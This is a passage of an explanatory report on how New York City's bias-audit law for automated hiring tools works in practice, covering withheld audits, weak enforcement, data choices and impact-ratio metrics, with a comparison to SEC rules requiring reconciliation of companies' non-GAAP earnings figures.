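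Nobody can calculate a compliance rate, because no reliable source gives the number of employers that use hiring software, let alone the number that use it in a way the law covers. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted audits. The compliance rate would be 100% if the law covered only those 14 and about 5% if it covered all 267. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, so it is hard to believe that the law covered only 14. The range also assumes that all 14 needed an audit, and Wright and colleagues note that some firms do more than a law requires, out of caution or to improve their reputation.

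Wright and colleagues propose reducing this uncertainty by basing the law's coverage on a tool's purpose. The law would then cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also recommend a common repository for audits, since the city keeps none. Their definition would make the absence of a published audit easier to interpret, but it would also require audits from employers that barely look at the score. A less burdensome option would be to require every employer with such software to disclose that it has it and give the reason for any exemption it claims.

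### Audits that employers did not post

The audits that employers posted were mostly favourable. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 audits included only 13 different reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

This pattern could arise because the tools treat groups fairly, vendors adjusted them to reach 0.8, auditors chose convenient data, or employers withheld bad results. Wright and colleagues think it unlikely that almost none of the employers used a tool with ratios below 0.8, but they say they can only speculate about the cause. The 386 ratios are also less evidence than they seem, because they come from few reports, with about 30 ratios each.

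One employer had posted an audit and taken it down before the study began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. Wright and colleagues suggest that the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but the employer did not answer when they asked. The timing casts some doubt on that explanation, because the city's rules require a summary to stay up for six months after the tool's last use. If the employer had used the tool for a covered decision after enforcement began on July 5, 2023, it should have kept the summary online until at least January 2024. If it had stopped before July, or if the law did not cover its tool, it could have removed the summary.

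Interviews by Groves and colleagues provide more direct evidence of withholding. They invited 42 people and interviewed 16 between July and December 2023, including auditors, lawyers and consultants who prepare companies for an audit. Wright and colleagues, who describe the interviews as a companion study, report that several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that, in their experience, many, perhaps most, tools on the market don't meet the four-fifths rule.

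The interviewees had seen unpublished results, so their accounts are stronger evidence than the pattern in the published ratios. They establish, as far as interviews can, that some employers withheld audits, but not how many did or whether the withheld results were worse than the published ones. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part, and those who accepted may have seen an unusual set of clients. Several of them also sell advice on reducing bias, so they benefit if people believe bias is common.

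In the interviews, one auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted that they must have handed over the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Other auditors told Groves and colleagues that they first had to persuade clients that an audit was worth the money. An employer that decides it isn't worth the money will have no results to hide. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance, and it would leave even less trace than a withheld audit.

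### Why posting can look riskier than silence

An employer might pay for an audit but withhold the results because a published ratio can be used as evidence in a discrimination case. The ordinance leaves applicants' existing rights to sue intact. According to Wright and colleagues, no federal body had promised to protect employers that publish such results. They suggest that lawyers may therefore advise a client that breaking the city's law is less risky than giving plaintiffs evidence.

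They put the largest possible city fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. But in one case they cite, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid less than that, $365,000, to settle a federal suit over software that rejected older applicants. The argument can still hold if the city's fine is unlikely enough. Suppose an employer sees a 1% chance of paying the full year's fine and thinks that posting a bad rating would add five percentage points to its chance of a $365,000 settlement. Not posting would then cost about $5,500 on average, and posting would cost about $18,000.

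An employer can reason this way without believing that its tool discriminates. A low ratio in a small group may be due to chance, but defending even a weak lawsuit costs money. A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out a lawsuit.

The four-fifths rule's federal standing weakened in 2026, after Wright and colleagues wrote, so an employer with a bad audit faces less risk from the federal government than it did in 2023. Private plaintiffs can still sue, so the employer still has a reason not to post the audit.

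### Enforcement

For the first two years, an employer that published no audit faced little risk of enforcement by the city. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

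DCWP checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The 17 potential problems have not been proved to be breaches, and one company can have several, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

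DCWP's reviewers took all 32 companies from lists of posted audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted no audit. This method also creates a perverse incentive, because an employer with a flawed audit could stay off the lists, and avoid such a review, by not publishing it.

DCWP relied mostly on complaints to reach silent employers, and it received very few, just two over the whole period according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt write that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would have limited use, because DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the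 suspected violation, and an applicant who never got a notice is unlikely to have either.

Sources disagree on whether DCWP can look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP may do so but rarely does. The Comptroller's staff showed one way to start, by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that make or use hiring tools.

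DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives two would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. According to Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells such audits, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

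The agency has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The briefing lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It is unclear whether DCWP has fined any employer under Local Law 144.

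*Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. A separate City Council bill, which Hoodline described in May, would create an office to take complaints about AI online and recommend enforcement. Neither measure changes which tools need an audit. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* listed no amendment to the rules and still described the July 2023 start of enforcement as upcoming.

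## New York City: how data and metrics shape the published numbers

New York City's rules fix the formula for the impact ratio but leave much of the choice of data to the employer, its vendor and the auditor.

### Which data an audit may use

DCWP requires auditors to use historical data, which its rules define as data from an employer's actual use of the tool on candidates. All other data counts as test data, whether it describes invented applicants or real ones who applied before the employer had the tool. An employer may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The employer's summary must then explain why the audit used test data and how the auditor obtained it. The rules don't define a statistically significant audit, so auditors decide how much data is enough.

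Auditors may pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own data, but the rules set no minimum for its share of the pool. Suppose one employer's tool advances 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.6. The vendor's other clients together had 49,500 applicants of each sex and advanced 50% of the men and 47.5% of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and the employer can post it even though its own ratio is far below the four-fifths mark. Pooling helps employers with few applicants. One of DCWP's examples is an employment agency whose six months of data are not enough for a separate audit.

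The rules limit the age of the audit to one year but not the age of the data. The period the data cover can change the results considerably. In a study from Barcelona, *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a public employment agency's hiring process using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who could choose the year could have reported either gap.

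The Barcelona totals also hid differences between groups. Men and women did about equally well overall, but women had an impact ratio of 0.786 for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs. The records included nobody aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Impact ratios can't detect this kind of exclusion because they are calculated only from people in the data.

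New York's rules also let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still justify the exclusion and give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to drop this exception because it allows auditors to omit groups the law should protect. In the 2020 census figures they cite, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders each make up far less than 2% of New Yorkers. If the city dropped the exception, readers could still see from the published counts when a ratio is based on only a few people.

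The rules do not tell auditors how to sample a client's records. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues for *Auditing Work* said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, so the remark is evidence that selective sampling is possible, but not of how often it happens.

Another auditor described clients who were "frugal" with data until early results indicated a problem, then gave full access. This can skew the published results even if every calculation is correct, because clients who retry with more data only after a bad result can replace an unlucky result but keep a lucky one. Interviewees also said that auditors often guess applicants' race or sex from their names, a practice *Auditing Work* describes as prohibited under the city's rules. One client had no data on sex and assumed an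 even split because the national population has one.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some vendors that had posted their own. A report can cover several tools or job positions, and counting each separately gave 116 audits.

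| Finding | Share | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Used historical data | 75% | Reports |
| Used test data | 16% | Reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% | Reports |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% | Audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% | Audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% | Audits |
| No date of the tool's first use found | 86% | Audits |
| No job position found | 62% | Audits |

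Some of the test data had little connection to the tools. In some audits, a random-number function generated the scores of imaginary applicants. When all scores come from the same random range, about half of each group will land above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real people. Another set of test data produced equal selection rates for every group.

Different employers also posted identical results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these audits probably include results from the same underlying analyses. They call such repeats silent duplicates. Pooled data could explain them, and some may be coincidences, but a JetBlue applicant who reads the company's audit can't tell how much of it is about JetBlue.

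Employers and auditors often posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they excluded it from their data. They found 2024 follow-up reports for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 report, in which case the second audit added little.

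Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues estimated how far this could change the results. Suppose n applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected s of them, and a further x applicants are of unknown race. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected them all:

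s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

If the tool selected 10 of 20 known Pacific Islanders and another 100 applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 92%. Dividing both ends of this range by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

On this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show what share of the ratios could be below 0.8 given the missing data, not how many tools actually have ratios that low.

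BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) reports on software from the vendor Eightfold that scores how well candidates match a job. Its race ratios, which range from 0.957 to 1, are based on 16.2 million applications. Another 60.3 million are of unknown race, an unusually large gap. The summary discloses this below its tables and gives an overall verdict of "PASS". To pass, a vendor has to meet BABL AI's own criteria, which require it to justify a ratio below 0.8 but not to raise it. BABL AI also states that it did not certify the model as free of bias.

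The people with missing data may differ from the rest. No more than half of a sample can score above its median, yet in this audit 62% of women and 60% of men did. BABL AI may have calculated the median from all the applications, including those of unknown sex. In that case, at most 46% of the applications of unknown sex scored above it, compared with 61% of the others. Alternatively, the calculation may have counted scores equal to the median as above it, and such scores would be common on a scale with only 11 values.

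### Why two counts of low ratios differ

More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied had at least one ratio below 0.8. The same researchers report that 96% of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* exceeded 0.8. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios.

A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios aren't independent, since Asian women, for example, count towards the figures for women, for Asians and for Asian women. But the calculation shows that many audits can contain a low ratio even when few ratios are low. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by combination as separate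 sets of results, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of those sets were breakdowns by sex alone, which have only two groups, both usually large.

The samples differ too. *Null Compliance* used 13 reports from autumn 2023 and counted each once, even if several employers had posted it. Gerchick and colleagues covered another year and counted an audit once for each organisation that posted it. Specialists sometimes mix up the units. Galdón-Clavell, for example, restates the share of passing ratios in *Null Compliance* as a share of passing audits.

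Both figures leave out audits that employers withheld and include low ratios that may come from a few people in a small group, so neither is the share of New York's hiring tools that disadvantage some group. Among the low results in the larger sample, 41% involved a non-White group with a rate below four-fifths of the White rate. The others followed no clear pattern.

### Scoring above the median

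New York's scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the sample's median. An earlier draft of the rules compared groups' average scores instead. The median gives auditors a common measure when employers use the same tool with different cut-offs, and it prevents a vendor from choosing the cut-off that makes its tool look best. But a median cut-off reflects an employer that advances half of its applicants, and many advance far fewer.

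Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The impact ratio depends on how many applicants the employer advances:

| Share of all applicants who advance | Rate for the higher-scoring group | Rate for the lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
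| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

An employer that follows the city's rules exactly and interviews the top 10% would post a ratio of 0.85 while advancing the lower-scoring group at 0.70 times the other group's rate.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither an average nor a single cut-off can reliably detect bias. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio of their pass rates at the median is 1 whatever the spreads. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, a cut-off of 64 would admit about 16% of the group with the wider spread and 1% of the other.

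The researchers also tested data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. For each of the ten models the company had trained, they compared results by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, replacing the company's cut-off with the median changed whether any group's ratio fell below 0.8. In three of those four, a ratio was below 0.8 with the company's cut-off but not with the median. The two methods gave the same result in the other 16, so the median was usually a fair guide for this company, although its cut-off was in the middle of the scale. An employer that takes only the top few candidates would have more reason to distrust the median.

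Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements: the average impact ratio across all possible cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. In the example with the 0.2 gap, the ratio is at least 0.8 as long as 32% or more of applicants advance, so the second measure is 0.68, below their suggested minimum of 0.8. Both measures give weight to cut-offs that no employer would use, such as advancing 90% of applicants. An auditor could adjust for this, but would have to choose how. The researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells hiring audits, but anyone can check their mathematical examples. An employer with one fixed cut-off could report the ratio at that cut-off as well as at the median.

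### A worked example: PwC's 2026 summary

PwC (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, published unusually complete figures for a hiring tool it planned to introduce in June 2026. It reserves the right to argue that the law does not cover the tool. The last column below is 100% minus the pass rate:

| Group | Applications | Pass rate | Impact ratio | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 86.22% | 1.00 | 13.78% |
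| White | 24,464 | 86.17% | 1.00 | 13.83% |
| Black or African American | 6,550 | 83.21% | 0.97 | 16.79% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6,674 | 80.27% | 0.93 | 19.73% |
| Asian | 41,715 | 70.27% | 0.81 | 29.73% |

Asian applicants have an impact ratio of 0.81, just above the four-fifths mark. In the same data, they are rejected about 2.2 times as often as applicants of two or more races. When most people pass, a large relative difference in rejection rates has only a modest effect on the ratio of pass rates. If the top group passed 95% of the time, another group could be rejected nearly five times as often and still have an impact ratio of 0.8.

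With this many applications, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 16 percentage points, but the summary doesn't show the cause. Asian applicants might have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications, or the screening might have disadvantaged them for reasons unrelated to the work.

PwC's data contained 95,715 records, but the race figures cover only 83,358. PwC removed incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review, and it left applicants of unknown race out of the race figures. It does not say how many it excluded for each reason. The figures by sex cover 87,026 applications, so at least 3,668 of the applications PwC analysed were from applicants of unknown race.

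The formula from Gerchick and colleagues gives a sense of how much the 12,357 records outside the race figures could matter. For the Asian ratio to fall below 0.8, the Asian pass rate would have to fall below 0.8 × 86.22%, or 68.98%. The tables show 29,312 successful Asian applications out of 41,715. Adding about 780 unsuccessful ones would be enough:

29,312 / (41,715 + 781) = 68.98%

That is about 6% of the records outside the race figures. If all 12,357 were from Asian applicants, the ratio could range from 0.63, if all had failed, to 0.89, if all had passed.

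PwC published enough counts to narrow this range. Subtracting its figures for combinations of race and sex from its totals shows that about 3,900 applications had a known sex but no known race, and that about 720 of them failed. Even if all 720 came from Asian applicants and none of the applications that passed in this group did, the ratio would still be 0.801. It could fall below 0.8 only if some of the other 8,450 or so records, which PwC either removed or couldn't classify by race or sex, were also counted. Some of those went to manual review and may not have failed. The calculation shows how sensitive the ratio is to missing records, but it isn't evidence that PwC did anything wrong.

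A more basic problem is that the meaning of "passed" is unclear. PwC had not yet used the tool, so the audit relied on applications from June 2025 to April 2026. The summary doesn't specify whether the new tool assessed these applications or whether the outcomes came from PwC's earlier process. If they came from the earlier process, the ratios describe that process rather than the new tool.

### Permitted choices, breaches and errors

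Many of the practices that make these audits hard to interpret are legal. The table applies DCWP's rules to them, assuming that the law covers the tool:

| Practice | Under the city's rules |
|---|---|
| Pooling data from many employers | Permitted, if each employer that has used the tool contributed data |
| Using data from an old or favourable period | Permitted, with an explanation of the data |
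| Measuring scores at the median when few applicants advance | Required |
| Omitting the ratio for a group under 2% | Permitted, if the summary gives the group's size, its rate and a reason |
| Replacing last year's report with a new one | Permitted, because only the latest audit must be online |
| Leaving out the auditor's name or the job position | Permitted |
| Leaving out the date of the tool's first use | Breach by the employer |
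| Using test data despite having enough historical data | Breach |
| Making up scores with a random-number function | Probably a breach, because a scoring rate must use scores from the tool |
| Printing a ratio above 1 | Error or departure from the formula |

Even for omissions that can break the law, the shares that Gerchick and colleagues report are not rates of lawbreaking. The researchers could not find a date of first use for 86% of audits, but some of those audits came from vendors, which have no duty to publish that date. An employer that published a report in 2023 and none afterwards broke the law only if it kept using the tool.

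Unacknowledged duplicate reports are harder to classify. *Null Compliance* argues that each employer must publish its own report, since each contributes different data to the pool. But according to DCWP's notice, several employers may rely on the same audit if they supply any historical data they have.

PwC's summary appears to have two gaps. First, it has no row for women of two or more races. By subtraction, this group submitted about 1,400 applications, under 2% of the total. The rules let the auditor omit the ratio for a group that small, but not the count and pass rate. About 86% of these applications passed, so the omission hides nothing unfavourable. Second, the rules require a separate count of applicants of unknown race or sex, and PwC gives none. It could reply that the rules refer to people the tool has assessed, and that its tool had not yet assessed anyone.

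Errors don't always favour the firm. In the Eightfold audit, BABL AI reports an impact ratio of 0.932 for men, which is lower than the 0.96 given by the scoring rates in the same table. It also reports 50.9 million applications with "at least" an unknown gender or race, but that total can't be smaller than the 53.2 million with an unknown gender. The 50.9 million could be the number of applications that lacked both.

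Ratios above 1 can have larger effects. The formula divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but some auditors divided by another group's rate. In one audit, the auditor seems to have ignored groups under 2% when choosing the divisor. Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 70% and the best of the larger groups has 50%. Dividing by 70% gives the larger group a ratio of 0.71, while dividing by 50% gives it a ratio of 1. Most of the other audits with ratios above 1 came from DCI Consulting Group, which described the method that produced them.

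### Proposed remedies

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, starting with a central archive. Employers would have to submit each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all on one website and keep old ones. This would stop employers from silently replacing results, and it would let readers spot duplicates and compare a tool from year to year. *Auditing Work*, by Groves and colleagues, also calls for a regulator to host the audits. An archive alone would not capture audits that employers withhold or never commission, so Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register an audit before they use a tool, and the agency to penalise those that don't.

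Under other recommendations, each report would follow a standard machine-readable format and state the tool's version, its date of first use and the period the data covers. Auditors would explain how they pooled and filtered the data, report differences at all cut-offs, and cover more characteristics, such as age and disability. They would also get more access to the system. If an auditor gives an overall verdict, published guidelines would define what counts as a pass.

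Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would restrict the data to the last 12 months and to hiring relevant to New York. This would remove two of the easiest ways to choose a favourable sample, but small employers would have less data, so their ratios would depend more on chance. Both researchers work for Eticas, which sells auditing software, and standard requirements would make audits easier to automate. They also point out that auditors depend on data from the firm they audit. They suggest that regulators re-examine a small random share of systems in depth by running the software with its developers and auditors. This could catch a firm that had selected favourable data before the auditor saw it, which a rule about the contents of a summary could not do.

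Gerchick and colleagues propose that audits report selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex, together with the range of ratios that the missing data allow. This is one of their easiest proposals to carry out. In PwC's case, the pass rate of applicants with no known race narrowed the range, but readers could calculate that rate only by subtracting one part of the table from another.

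## Company earnings reports: self-defined profit figures and the rule that they be reconciled

New York employers have posted hiring audits only since 2023, so researchers have had little time to see how employers adapt to the rules. Company earnings reports offer a longer record. Every quarter, companies listed in the United States announce their results in a press release and file a fuller report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The press release often features a profit figure that the company has defined itself. Since 2003, the SEC has required companies to show how each such figure differs from the standard one, and accounting researchers have compared what companies did before and after this requirement.

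### How leaving out two costs turns a loss into a profit

US companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The SEC defines a non-GAAP measure as a number for a company's performance, financial position or cash flow that leaves out amounts included in the closest GAAP figure (freewritings.law, *Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, 2025). Companies often call the result "adjusted" or "core" earnings.

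Suppose a software company has the following year, in millions of dollars and ignoring tax:

| Item | GAAP | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Salaries, computing and other running costs | −88 | −88 |
| Shares given to staff as pay | −9 | left out |
| Closing an office | −8 | left out |
| Profit or loss | −5 | 12 |

The company can defend leaving out both costs. It may never close another office, so the cost of closing one is a poor guide to next year, and paying staff in shares uses no cash. But the company will probably pay staff in shares again next year, and every new share reduces the existing owners' portion of the business.

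An investor who wants to forecast next year's profit might therefore exclude the cost of the office closure but include share-based pay. That gives a profit of $3 million, which isn't in either column of the table. The investor can calculate it only because the table lists the two costs separately. Someone who reads only "adjusted profit of $12 million" can't do this, and won't know that the company made a loss.

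### The nearest standard figure, a reconciliation and equal prominence

Self-defined profit figures spread quickly in the late 1990s. In December 2001, after several accounting scandals, the SEC warned that they could mislead investors. The following month it brought a case against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, whose earnings release had given a profit figure that excluded a large one-time charge but included an undisclosed one-time gain. *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) reports that the company's shares fell by roughly 10% that day relative to the return expected from the market's movement.

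In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress then told the SEC to write rules. The SEC proposed them that year in *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, and they took effect in March 2003. *Regulation G* requires a company that publishes a non-GAAP measure to present with it the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, a table showing item by item how the two differ. The software company's reconciliation would start at the loss of 5, add back 9 for share-based pay and 8 for the office, and arrive at 12. For forecasts, a company has to give numbers only as far as it can without unreasonable effort.

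Regulation G covers executives' spoken and written statements and bans misleading measures, as the Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators* explains. Item 10(e) of the SEC's Regulation S-K also requires official filings and earnings press releases to give the GAAP figure at least as much prominence as the adjusted figure. The law firm Pillsbury gives the example of discussing net income before an adjusted figure and in at least the same font size.

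The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff answers last updated in December 2022, counts a measure as too prominent if it appears in a headline without the GAAP figure, or if the company calls it "record performance" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently. A reconciliation also breaks the rule if it starts from the company's own figure and works back to the GAAP one.

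Other answers cover what a company leaves out. A measure may mislead if it excludes one-time charges but keeps one-time gains from the same period. It may also mislead if it excludes a type of cost that the company counted last year and the company doesn't explain the change. A company can't call a cost "non-recurring" if it had a similar one in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have another within the next two. It can still leave the cost out, as long as it uses a different word and the measure as a whole doesn't mislead.

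The staff also think some measures could mislead so badly that reconciliation, even with extensive, detailed disclosure about each adjustment, would not fix them. A company can produce such a measure by excluding normal, recurring cash costs of running the business.

Penalties have been small. ADT, a home security company, paid $100,000 in the first case the SEC brought over equal prominence after its staff issued guidance on the subject, according to Mondaq (2019).

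### Do companies leave out costs to inform investors or to mislead them?

If a company leaves out a cost because it will not recur, the cost should not predict later costs. Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman (2003), in *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings*, found that excluded costs often did predict later ones, and called them "far from unimportant". These were mostly the vaguer exclusions. Special items, the accounting term for costs labelled unusual or infrequent, predicted little about the future.

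Managers also have a short-term reason to exclude costs. Stock analysts publish forecasts of each company's earnings, and investors reward companies that meet them. In *Do Managers Define Non-GAAP Earnings to Meet or Beat Analyst Forecasts?* (2013), Doyle, Jennings and Soliman found evidence that managers choose exclusions to reach the forecast. The result held when they controlled for other ways of reaching it, such as changing when revenue and costs are recorded, cutting spending, or persuading analysts to lower their forecasts.

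They also found that managers excluded more costs when the state of the balance sheet made it harder to change the timing of revenue and costs. A regulator that closes off one method may therefore push companies towards another. Investors were less impressed by good news that came with exclusions, so they seem to have partly understood what managers were doing.

Most one-off items are costs, so a manager who wants to inform investors and one who wants a higher profit figure will both exclude them. This makes it hard to tell an honest exclusion from a self-serving one. Curtis, McVay and Whipple (2014), in *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Information in the Presence of Transitory Gains*, avoided this problem by studying one-off gains, such as profit from selling a building. Excluding a gain makes the figure more informative but lower, so the two motives lead to different choices.

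Curtis and colleagues read 1,920 quarterly earnings announcements from 2004 to 2009 that included a one-off gain of at least one cent per share. In 47% of them, the company mentioned the gain within ten sentences of first stating its GAAP earnings per share, and gave either its earnings per share without the gain or the gain's effect per share. Therma-Wave, a maker of measuring equipment, reported a profit of 7 cents per share and said straight afterwards that this included a gain of about 23 cents, so readers could see that it would otherwise have lost 16 cents. Louisiana-Pacific, a building materials company, gave the same kind of information but at the bottom of the third page. The researchers classed announcements like that one as opaque.

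Opacity doesn't prove an intent to mislead, because some companies never publish adjusted figures. Curtis and colleagues therefore looked for companies that also had a one-off loss of similar size within four quarters of the gain, and found 202 cases:

| When did the company clearly report earnings without the one-off item? | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| For both the gain and the loss | 38% |
| For the loss only | 28% |
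| For neither | 25% |
| For the gain only | 10% |

Curtis and colleagues conclude that informing investors is the most common motive, and the table's first row is significantly larger than its second. But about 42% of the companies that clearly excluded the loss did not exclude the gain, which supports a less comfortable reading. Two quarters are not much evidence about any one company, so some of these companies may have had an innocent reason.

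Another finding in the study also counts against simple manipulation. In 27% of all the announcements, the gain made the difference between meeting analysts' forecast and missing it. If companies obscured gains mainly to reach forecasts, such cases should have been more common among the opaque announcements, but they were about equally common in both groups.

The way a company presented the gain nevertheless affected its share price. When companies were clear about the gain, it had no significant effect on the price at the announcement or afterwards. When they were opaque, the price rose at the announcement, as though investors expected the gain to recur, and fell when the company filed its full report, on average two weeks later. Analysts were also more likely to count a gain as ordinary earnings when the company was opaque about it.

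About 90% of the announcements gave the dollar amount of the gain, so a diligent reader could have subtracted it immediately. Companies could still mislead investors for two weeks by leaving the subtraction to them. The opaque companies were also smaller and had weaker underlying earnings, which may explain some of the difference.

### What changed after the SEC intervened

Kolev and colleagues measured whether companies became more honest about the costs they excluded. Their data covered 7,904 companies and 104,954 company-quarters from 1998 to 2004, with an equal number of quarters before and after mid-2001. For each dollar a company excluded, they estimated how much lower its operating profit was over the next four quarters. The estimate would be zero for a cost that never recurred and $4 for one that recurred in full every quarter.

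Before mid-2001, each dollar of excluded costs predicted 55 cents of costs over the following year, compared with 24 cents afterwards. Most excluded costs were therefore closer to one-off than to permanent even before the SEC acted, and they became more so.

Part of this improvement may come from a change in which companies were in the data. Among the 2,126 companies with nearly complete records, Kolev and colleagues found that the figure was already 29 cents in the first period and did not change significantly. It is also hard to attribute the improvement to the reconciliation rule in particular, because the second period started before the SEC's warning and included a recession, several accounting scandals and almost two years without Regulation G.

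Kolev and colleagues also identified 28 companies that had regularly excluded costs and then stopped completely. Each dollar these companies had excluded predicted $1.71 of later costs, far more than at other companies. When their press releases had given an adjusted figure, the researchers could trace it back to GAAP earnings in only 55% of cases, compared with 71% for similar companies that had not stopped. The sample is small, but the results suggest that scrutiny led some of the worst offenders to stop excluding costs.

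Other companies seem to have moved costs to a different category. Suppose the software company's $8 million for closing an office includes $3 million of severance of the kind it pays every year. A reconciliation would show the $8 million and add up correctly, but readers couldn't tell that $3 million of it belonged in running costs. An auditor has little reason to object, because the move doesn't change the GAAP loss.

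Kolev and colleagues found signs of this when they split the exclusions in two. The vaguer exclusions improved, from $1.73 of later costs per dollar to $1.07, but special items got worse. Before mid-2001, each dollar of special items was associated with 56 cents of higher operating profit over the next year, perhaps because closing an office saves money. Afterward, the figure was only 27 cents. With a different set of statistical controls, special items went from having almost no connection with later profit to being followed by 20 cents of costs per dollar. This result also held among the companies with nearly complete records, so it is more robust than the overall improvement. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody checked the companies' books to see which costs they had relabelled.

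Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, compared the periods before and after the rules took effect in March 2003. Their data covered 2,138 US companies from March 2000 to February 2005, according to a summary by HKUST (2010). After the rules took effect, companies excluded costs slightly less often and in smaller amounts, and became slightly less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. But they also became less willing to exclude costs that really were one-off, so the earnings they announced included more of these costs, and share prices responded less to those earnings. The rules therefore discouraged some useful disclosure as well as misleading disclosure.

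A later study, *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers’ Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* (Black, Christensen and colleagues, 2017), found a similar improvement in the figures that managers themselves published. It reports that managers became less likely to exclude recurring costs that analysts had left in, and less likely to use exclusions to hit earnings targets.

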